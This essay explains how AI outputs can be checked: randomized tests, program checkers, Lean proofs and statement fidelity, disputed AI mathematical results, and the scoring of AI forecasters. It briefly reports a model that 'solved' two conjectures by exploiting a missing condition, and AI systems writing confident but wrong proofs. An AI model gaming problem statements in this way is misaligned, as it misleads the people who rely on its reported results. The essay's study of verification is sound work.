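In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a language model had found. People had looked for one for decades. Roughly, the conjecture is that a function built from polynomials can be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. The counterexample fits into a single social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. It is a function in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several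 inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can confirm this. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that one mathematician told the magazine Fortune that people can check the example but that it doesn't explain why the conjecture fails. As with the AI-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the missing explanation is no reason to doubt the answer.

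A certificate is extra material that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. Here the function is a certificate that the conjecture is false. If the conjecture had been true, no single function could have proved it. Often only one of the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question has a short certificate.

### Checking a large multiplication with coin flips

Computer scientists have found cheap checks even for some answers that come with no certificate. The standard example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. A system claims that multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) A and B gives a third matrix C. With n rows and n columns, the usual method of multiplying takes about n³ steps. Freivalds's test is much shorter:

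1. Flip n coins to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
4. Pass C if the two columns are equal.

Each multiplication by a column takes about n² steps, so a round takes about 3n². If n is 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of a trillion.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system gives 51 instead of 50. There are four equally likely columns r:

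| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

The wrong matrix passes half the time, and no wrong matrix of any size passes more often. Suppose C has an error in column k, and every coin flip except the k-th is held fixed. Changing that flip from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr, in the row with the error, by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values of the flip, so at least one of them exposes the error.

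After 20 rounds, each with new coin flips, the probability that a wrong C has passed every round is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. A correct C always passes, so the likelihood ratio is above a million. If the system had only a 1% chance of being right beforehand, 20 passes raise the odds that C is correct to more than 10,000 to 1.

Freivalds's bound holds for every wrong matrix C, even one designed to deceive the tester, because the tester chooses r at random and the system must commit to C before it sees r. The consistency checks on the chess engine gave no such assurance, because the number of wrong evaluations they caught depended on which mistakes the engine made.

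### Checking programs, and people who make mistakes

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea in the late 1980s and called it program checking. A program checker tests a program's answer for one input, and it may run the same program on other inputs to do so. It must accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and it must nearly always reject the answer if it is wrong.

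One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If it answers "the same", the checker uses further questions to work out which point corresponds to which, and tests the match directly. If it answers "different", the checker secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks whether the result is the same as the first network. A correct program always gets this right when the networks differ. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both, so the program can only guess which one the checker picked, and each round exposes the wrong answer half the time. This consistency check therefore has a known chance of exposing any wrong answer, and the checker never has to solve the original problem.

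Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the same decade, extend this to a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with little. The verifier must accept true claims with high probability, and must rarely accept false ones no matter what the prover does. These requirements bound the pass rates for true and false claims, so an interactive proof guarantees a minimum likelihood ratio.

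Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that a single prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues reached with two debaters. His method requires someone to state the problem exactly so that it can be translated into equations, while a debate requires only a judge who can settle the last small claim.

The classical theory also assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, because a person can get even a simple check wrong. In their protocol, the person asks for one detail at a time, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Each round has some chance that the model answers adequately and some chance that the person checks the answer correctly. They prove that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of these chances over all the rounds.

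More checks therefore reduce false passes but also reject more true claims. For example, suppose each check, done properly, exposes a false claim at least half the time, the person botches 3% of checks, and the model always answers adequately. The guarantees are then:

| Rounds | True claims accepted, at least | False claims accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 53% |
| 5 | 86% | 4% |
| 7 | 81% | 1% |
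| 20 | 54% | 0.0003% |

A review of five to seven rounds accepts at least 80% of true claims and at most 5% of false ones. Twenty rounds give a far higher likelihood ratio but reject almost half of the true claims.

In practice the person's error rate won't stay at 3%. Zhang and colleagues let it depend on expertise, on how demanding each check is, and on how much of a fixed amount of effort the person can give each check. In an example with assumed levels of difficulty, five small random checks of a matrix product met both targets, while multiplying the matrices out with the same total effort did not. They have not measured these error rates in people. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier and ordinary exam questions, which have no built-in chance of exposing a mistake. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only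 some pairs of models.

### Splitting an answer into steps

A person can break many answers into smaller claims. A tester might split a long derivation into its lines, or a generated biography into single facts to compare with a reference work. Each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but small error rates add up across the pieces.

Suppose a checker passes 98% of sound steps (a 2% false-alarm rate) and 20% of faulty ones. An answer with 50 sound steps passes with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the checker wrongly flags about 64% of such answers. An answer with 49 sound steps and one faulty step passes about 7.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 36.4 ÷ 7.4, or about 4.9, the same as for a single step (98 ÷ 20), because false alarms on the other 49 steps reject both kinds of answer at the same rate. As answers get longer, the checker therefore passes a smaller share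 of sound ones, but the likelihood ratio doesn't change. To pass 90% of sound 50-step answers, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

One remedy is to check any flagged step again and clear it if it passes the second time. If the two checks are independent, sound answers then pass 98% of the time, but a faulty step has two chances to pass and does so 36% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.8. If the checker's errors are systematic, the second check changes nothing.

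Experiments with people suggest that these error rates can be high. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Some errors get past even a perfect step checker. Suppose an AI system concludes that an old bridge can carry a new tram, because the tram weighs 40 tonnes and the bridge can hold 60. Both steps may pass while the conclusion is wrong:

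- The decomposition may be wrong. The steps show that the bridge can hold a tram once, but the city wanted to know whether it could carry trams every day for thirty years.
- The answer may omit a consideration. Two trams can meet in the middle, and no step mentions this.
- A premise from outside may be false. The figure of 60 tonnes matches the original drawings, but the bridge has rusted since.

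A checker who sees one step at a time has no reason to object to any of these. Someone has to judge whether the whole argument answers the question, which may take as much expertise as producing the answer did.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect step checker, and it badly needs one because a confident written proof can be weak evidence. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians called First Proof set ten research problems. They found that AI systems produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American. Models have improved a great deal since then, but readers still can't tell a sound proof from a faulty one by its tone.

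In a formal proof, the author writes the theorem and every inference in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel tests each inference against fixed rules. If it accepts a proof with no gaps, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions that the file uses. False alarms and missed errors, which weakened the 50-step check, practically disappear, even for proofs with millions of steps. A bug in the kernel could in principle let an error through, so users can repeat the check with another program. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool for judging Lean proofs that can run a second kernel as well as Lean's own.

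The kernel does not check statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means what the original question meant. For example, in ordinary mathematics, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. But Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero to give 0, so x = 0 satisfies the equation, and Lean will accept a valid proof that such a number exists.

Careful experts make subtler mistakes. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. One version of the argument bounds the density inside a sphere of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. A critic noticed in 2017 that this version let the constant c differ from one packing to another, whereas the intended statement needs a single c for all packings. The two versions differ only in whether "for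 every packing" comes before or after "there is a constant c".

Unfaithful statements can also make up a larger share of the statements a system proves than of those it writes. They are often easier to prove, since a slip may make a statement nearly trivial. Suppose a model writes formal versions of 100 open problems and gets five of them wrong. It then proves four of the 95 faithful statements and three of the five unfaithful ones. Lean accepts all seven proofs, but three of them don't answer the original question. In this invented example, a 5% error rate in statements leads to a 43% error rate in results. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, warns of subtle inaccuracies in such statements and relies on human review to catch them.

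A Lean proof may also cover less than the announcement that comes with it. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has a smooth correspondence with that sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) compares the Lean code with the six accompanying papers. The Lean theorem proves that at least one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, and the lead paper uses a different method from the Lean proof. Readers can rely on the Lean proof for the disproof, but the additional results still need checking. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published material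 supports a narrower claim than OpenAI had announced.

### Ten results and 218 definitions

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or major advances on, ten long-standing problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the computation to find the results at roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with help from OpenAI's model, which also wrote a formal proof of each result in Lean.

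Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a human reader would have to check. The kernel checks the proofs, which total 20.6 MB, so people need to read only the statements. OpenAI had put these in separate files, which total 55.6 KB, about 1/379 the size of the proofs.

The difficulty lies in the definitions. The statement files contain 218 local definitions, which define concepts afresh instead of using the versions in Lean's shared library, which many people have already examined. The statements on two of the problems need only three definitions each. The one on the closest vector problem, a question about lattices that matters for cryptography, needs 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare every local definition with the concept's usual meaning. According to the project's records, AI agents did the review, though Kallel and El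 Louadi note that this doesn't prove that no person read the statements.

Reading can become a bottleneck even when each file is short. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more articles, many with Lean proofs. If a specialist needed two days to compare each main statement with the question it was meant to answer, all 722 would take about 1,400 working days. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He is right that most people who trust Lean haven't followed the proof. Lean is still an unusually good authority because anyone can rerun the check, whereas a person who vouches that the statement matches the intended question offers no comparable check.

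### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results led to a public dispute. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Every group has an associated structure, its von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same one. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that different groups never share an algebra if they have both ICC ("infinite conjugacy classes") and property (T). OpenAI's model constructed different groups that have both properties and share an algebra.

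Within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced all 37,000 lines of the Lean code and found that the construction fails. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the critique's author objected that the groups aren't ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique's author listed an institution that seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Some participants decided who was right by asking language models. By 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public record of a qualified specialist reading the 223 lines of the formal statement and explaining what they mean. The critique was still circulating on 13 September, when theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quoted its abstract, in which the author claims to have formalised the objections in Lean too.

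Both sides therefore had code that Lean accepted. Unless Lean is faulty, it can't accept proofs of both a statement and its negation, so the two pieces of code must concern different formal objects. Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics, but they report that OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way, which does much to settle the dispute. If they are right, Lean's kernel has already confirmed that the groups in the code are ICC, because it would have rejected a proof that applied a lemma to a group the lemma doesn't cover. Even if those groups differ from the ones the manuscript describes, which would be a mistake in the manuscript, they would still refute the conjecture.

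An objection would have to concern some other definition. Kallel and El Louadi point to property (T), which the code tests only against spaces in the same "universe" (one of Lean's size classes) as the group. This is probably harmless for countable groups like these, by a standard argument.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a second counterexample to the conjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol mainly found it under his guidance, and he had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Lean checked selected parts, and Zhou revised and checked the rest himself. He also explains OpenAI's construction in terms that a specialist can follow, and treats it as correct. In its basic pair of groups, one contains an operation that first returns everything to its starting point after exactly four repetitions, and the other contains no such operation, so they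 can't be the same group. Both constructions rely on the algebra losing some information about how a group's elements combine. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, also presents OpenAI's groups as a valid counterexample. The dispute seems to have faded as a result, though apparently no expert has ruled on OpenAI's own 223 lines.

### A counterexample that people digested

An earlier OpenAI result had a smoother reception. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected rescaled grids to be close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs, by a factor that grows as a power of n. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians presented a short version of the proof that they had verified themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work in number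 theory (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*).

Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different receptions to the readers. In May, named experts had put the argument into a form that other experts could evaluate. Nobody had done this for the Connes result in August, although its formal statement was shorter than the May argument. This explanation seems partly right. But "in a day" overstates the speed, because mathematicians had received early access to the argument and checked it before the announcement, as the blog Xena (2026) notes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. The comparison also rests on two results, and the Connes result is the only one of the ten August results over which Kallel and El Louadi report such a dispute. The comparison does show that an author can arrange for others to read an argument before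 it is announced.

### Whether a machine can check meaning

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program can fully take over the checking of statement fidelity. They adapt an argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made in 1988 about computer programs and physical machines:

1. A program can compare a formal statement S with an informal question Q only if someone supplies a formal version of Q, which we can call S′.
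2. The program can then test whether S and S′ are equivalent.
3. Whether S′ means the same as Q is the original problem again.
4. The process can end only when someone judges, without a proof, that a formal statement means what the question meant.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that nobody can *prove* fidelity. A tester rarely needs a proof. It is enough to have a check that passes faithful statements much more often than unfaithful ones, and a language model that reads formal statements might be such a check. Testers could measure its two pass rates on statements that experts have already judged. Kallel and El Louadi reply that such a collection contains only questions somebody has already paired with a formal statement, so it can't certify the match for a new one. That is true, but any test on surrogate questions leaves this uncertainty. It doesn't set machines apart from people,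 because a human expert's judgement also comes without a proof.

People also don't have to start from scratch with each statement. Once experts have agreed on a library definition of property (T), a computer can check a proof that a local definition is equivalent to it. Where the library has no such definition, a tester can require proofs of simple facts that should follow from the local one. For example, every finite group has property (T) and the group of integers under addition doesn't, so a definition that gets either wrong is faulty. Like the tests for forecasts, these check only necessary conditions, so a wrong definition could still pass them all. Some human judgement is still needed, but much less than it would take to check 218 unfamiliar definitions for every batch of ten results.

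### How experts divided the work

Two groups of experts divided the work this way in November 2026. The first, a committee of five led by the physicist David Gross, examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The committee relied on Lean to check the inferences. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements were the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use, and whether the formal text matched the informal text.

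The committee found that the theorem offered as the test of OpenAI's claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had reported that they had checked the first submission, though they added that it didn't properly credit the earlier work it rests on.

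This case supports both sides of the argument about fidelity. Lean accepted the weaker theorem, and only people who knew the physics saw what was missing. But once they had stated their requirements formally, a computer could decide whether the submission met them. Experts could use the same tests to check other claimed constructions of the theory with much less work.

The second group dealt with a result whose practical meaning was harder to judge than its validity. On 16 November, Anthropic gave cryptographers machine-checked proofs of several theorems about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later.

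The main theorem describes an attack by a quantum computer. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than anyone had expected, but the theorem doesn't establish how much it needs at the sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. The new attack is far faster at n = 4,096, taking 2¹⁷²⁸ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but far slower at n = 256, taking 2⁵¹² instead of 2²⁵⁶. The panel described a similar situation. Against the current US standards, Anthropic's attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far out of reach. The panel expected improvements, and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could. This advice could not have come from a formal proof, because it depends on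 how fast an attack is likely to improve and on the weaknesses of the systems now in use.

The panel also gave some weight to Anthropic's failure to find a faster attack by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems. A successful attack is usually easy to confirm, since the attacker can break a key, but there is no similar proof that these systems are secure. Instead, people usually come to trust systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, as Anthropic (2026) describes in a joint statement with OpenAI about separate weaknesses in older cryptography. A failed attack by a strong AI system is better evidence of security than a failed attack by a weak one, but how much better depends on how often the strong system would find a weakness if one existed.

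### Tasks with few checkable parts

Most of these successes come from mathematics, where people can state the question exactly and a computer can check nearly everything else. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This may be partly because developers can automatically reward a model for a proof that Lean accepts, but not for sound advice. If so, AI systems are weakest on the tasks where their outputs are hardest to check. Users may also overrate a system's advice because they have seen it prove theorems.

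Kallel and El Louadi think the problem of fidelity also arises in areas such as financial models and compliance rules, where a program can check whether an output follows the written specification, but people must decide whether the specification captures what they wanted. They recommend giving named people time to review the specification. In open-ended work, there may be no specification to review.

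For example, a city might ask an AI system whether to build a tram line. Officials can check the arithmetic, look up the sources and confirm the legal requirements. They can't check the passenger forecast until the line has been running for some time, and they may never learn how well buses would have done instead. Suppose the recommendation depends on ten claims all being true. Nine pass perfect checks, but the tenth can't be checked and has a 50% chance of being true. The case for the tram line then has at most a 50% chance of being sound, although a report that lists nine passes out of ten could make it look like 90%.

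## Outcomes that are revealed later

If the city builds the tram line, officials can eventually count the passengers and compare the number with the AI system's forecast. The count comes too late to help them decide whether to build, but it can help them decide how far to trust the system's next forecast. Later outcomes therefore mostly validate systems, by adding to their track records, and do little to validate a single answer when it is needed.

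The main advantage of outcomes revealed later is that they are independent of the models. Consistency checks, votes, peer prediction and debate all rely on what models or their judges believe, so an error that everyone shares can pass. A proof checker is also independent, but it works only for questions that somebody can state exactly. The three models that Spiro tested each overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Comparing the models with one another would have shown mainly that they agreed, whereas comparing them with the outcomes revealed their shared bias.

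### Scoring forecasts

A forecasting question can be resolved only if its wording specifies in advance what will count as a yes. "Will the tram be a success?" may lead only to disagreement because it doesn't define success. A question that can be resolved is "Will the tram carry at least 40,000 passengers on an average weekday in March 2031, according to the transport authority?"

A single outcome says little about a probability, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Testers therefore average over many questions, usually with the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first happens:

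Brier score = [(0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.137

Squaring the errors makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and reports a probability r, expects a Brier score of 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r². Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. If the rule used absolute differences instead of squares, the expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for 100%, so a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

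Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A second forecaster might say 90% on 30 days, 27 of them wet, and about 4% on the other 70, three of them wet. The second forecaster is also calibrated but has a Brier score of about 0.06.

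Good overall calibration can also hide bias on the most consequential questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A tester should therefore check calibration on the kind of question at stake, which leaves fewer resolved questions to use.

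### Where AI forecasters stand

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Winning one cup is weak evidence of skill, though. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that a cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. Midway through the summer contest, only two of the spring's top ten humans were repeating their success.

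Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the professionals' average lead per question, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. On a yes/no question, one point is roughly a 1% difference in the probability that the two teams gave to what happened.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points) |
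|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points, so either team could really be 6 points better. Metaculus gave the same warning about its spring result. In that contest the professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the averages were close.

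Strong individuals still stand out, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. Using more bots does not by itself improve their results either. A team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

In July 2026 another benchmark gave a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports objections to the comparison. The human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions depend heavily on data, and AI developers get several attempts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, the kind of interest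 Goldman tells novices to look out for, but the objections seem fair. They apply less to the Metaculus comparison, in which both teams answer the same questions in the same season.

Contests of this kind largely prevent leakage, which occurs when a system has access to the answers during the test. In the spring, the bots forecast events due between January and May 2026 whose outcomes nobody knew yet, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Otherwise, a bot could have built up an excellent record by copying people, and that record wouldn't have shown how well it would do on questions that people can't answer. Some risk of copying remains, because a bot with web access may still find a betting market on the same event.

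### Testing on past questions

A backtest asks a system about events that have already happened, so it takes an afternoon rather than the months a contest takes. But the system may have read about the outcomes during training. Paleka and colleagues note that this is hard to rule out when developers don't disclose their training data. For their own study, they used only events from after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

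Spiro's questions went back to 2019, so some leakage was likely. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions that had possibly leaked, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242 and Claude Sonnet's from 0.161 to 0.212. This comparison can't show how much of the models' apparent skill came from memory, because a filter for confident correct answers removes easy questions along with leaked ones. Dropping 27% of the questions, all with errors near zero, would raise the average error by about 37% even if nothing had leaked, and the three models' scores rose by 32% to 36%.

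Leakage can occur even when the model has memorised nothing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several less obvious routes. For example, a search engine restricted to pages dated before the event can still leak information about the outcome, because publishers update old pages and the engine's ranking may reflect what became important later.

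The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a bridge will collapse by 2040. That question can have resolved by then only if the bridge collapsed, so a model could correctly answer yes without knowing anything about bridges. Questions written from news articles have a similar bias, because articles mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues reduced this bias in a 2024 study by having a model change key details so that more of the answers would be no.

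Even without leakage, the results of a backtest covering a few months may depend on a few big events. If forty questions all depend on one election, a forecaster who bets heavily on the right candidate will look skilled on all forty. The safest procedure is to record forecasts now and score them once the outcomes are known.

### Chess positions that computers later solved

Some late answers come from calculation instead of events. An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the exact result, with perfect play, of every chess position with few enough pieces. A program builds it backwards:

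1. It marks every checkmate as a loss for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

Since 2012, complete tablebases have covered chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. People and engines had already judged many of these positions, so their judgments could then be checked against the correct results.

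A chess endgame shows that expert consensus can be badly wrong. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which they believed a lone knight could hold out against two bishops. Chess players accepted this for more than a century, and a poll of grandmasters in 1980 would have found strong agreement with it. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a program to work through every position with these pieces and found that the bishops usually win, though they may need as many as 66 moves.

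A tester can also check Leela Chess Zero against an endgame tablebase. With seven pieces on the board, the true value of a position is −1, 0 or 1, so an evaluation of 0.4 can be treated as a forecast. If the engine is calibrated, the true values of the positions it scores near 0.4 should average about 0.4. The tester has to make sure that the engine can't consult a tablebase during the test and that its developers didn't use one in training, since either would give it the answers. The larger difficulty is that tablebases can't check crowded middlegame positions, which have far more than seven pieces, and an engine that judges endgames well may be worse at those.

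### A model's confidence and its later proofs

Mathematics also provides late answers, when somebody settles an open problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used this to test a model's estimates of what it could solve. On 12 August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. They told it to choose problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September, and Lean checked its proofs.

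The success count excludes 13 problems. Eight turned out to have been solved before the model gave its probabilities, and three had no clear true-or-false answer. The model answered the other two correctly as written, but by exploiting a missing condition, so it hadn't solved the problems that mathematicians cared about. It solved nine of the remaining 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
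|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Solving nine research problems in three weeks is a remarkable achievement, but the model's own probabilities implied about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. A forecaster who knew in advance to always say 10% would have scored 0.093.

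The model's stated confidence was still somewhat informative about which problems it would solve. When a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71). A check that passed problems with a stated chance of at least 75% would have passed four of the nine that the model went on to solve and 13 of the 78 others. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is useful for choosing which problems to try first. But with only nine successes, the 71% could easily be 55% or 85%. Several of the nine also shared a method, so they amount to fewer than nine separate tests.

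In the study, the model predicted whether it would find a proof or a counterexample, not whether the conjecture was true. Failing to find either doesn't show that a conjecture is true or false, so a model could overestimate its chance of finding one and still be well calibrated about which conjectures are true. Testing that would require asking the model how likely each conjecture is to be true, then waiting for the 75 open problems to be solved.

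### How many outcomes a tester needs

Suppose a system must be right more than 90% of the time, and it is in fact right 95% of the time. A tester wants an 80% chance of confirming that it beats the standard, using the usual test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of resolved questions needed is about:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 240

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the final 0.05 is the difference between the two accuracies. Comparing two systems on separate sets of questions takes more questions, about 435 for each system, because both accuracies are then uncertain.

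The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the 240 questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between the results in each group, they provide about as much information as 86 independent ones (240 ÷ 2.8). Forecasting questions often come in such groups, since one war or recession can determine the answers to many of them.

Confirming a small difference in scores takes a very large sample. If scores varied as much as they did in the summer Metaculus contest, confirming a lead of 0.26 points would take more than a thousand times as many questions as that contest had. Nobody will run a contest that large, and a gap that small wouldn't matter to most users.

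Rare failures are harder still. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

largest failure rate consistent with no failures in n trials ≈ 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

A perfect record on 300 trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below one in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure. That many trials is feasible for a program that sorts mail, but for a system that gives advice on bridges, it would mean waiting to see whether 30,000 bridges hold up.

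### Answers that come too late

Many of the most important forecasts are about events decades away. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, partly because nobody could score the forecasts sooner. By 2028, the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, will be long out of date, so the scores will be for systems that few people still use.

A system's score on questions that resolve soon can be a very poor guide to how well it does on the rest, because over short periods the world mostly stays as it is. If each treaty in some class has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, a forecaster who always predicts survival will be right about 99% of the time over three months, but only 36% of the time over twenty years (0.95²⁰). The three-month record would be excellent, but it would not be evidence that the forecaster understands treaties.

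Testers can get better evidence about long-range forecasts by scoring shorter ones at several horizons, such as a week, a month and a year, and comparing each with a forecast of no change. If the system's advantage over that baseline shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens, users have a reason to distrust its twenty-year forecasts. An advantage that holds up at one year is encouraging, but extrapolating from one year to twenty is still a guess.

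A second possibility is to train a model only on text from before, say, 1990 and ask it about 2010. Researchers can then check its long-range forecasts immediately. But such a model has much less training data than a current one, and any later text in that data would leak the answers.

Scored questions can differ from the rest in ways other than distance in time. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

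### Outcomes that a decision hides

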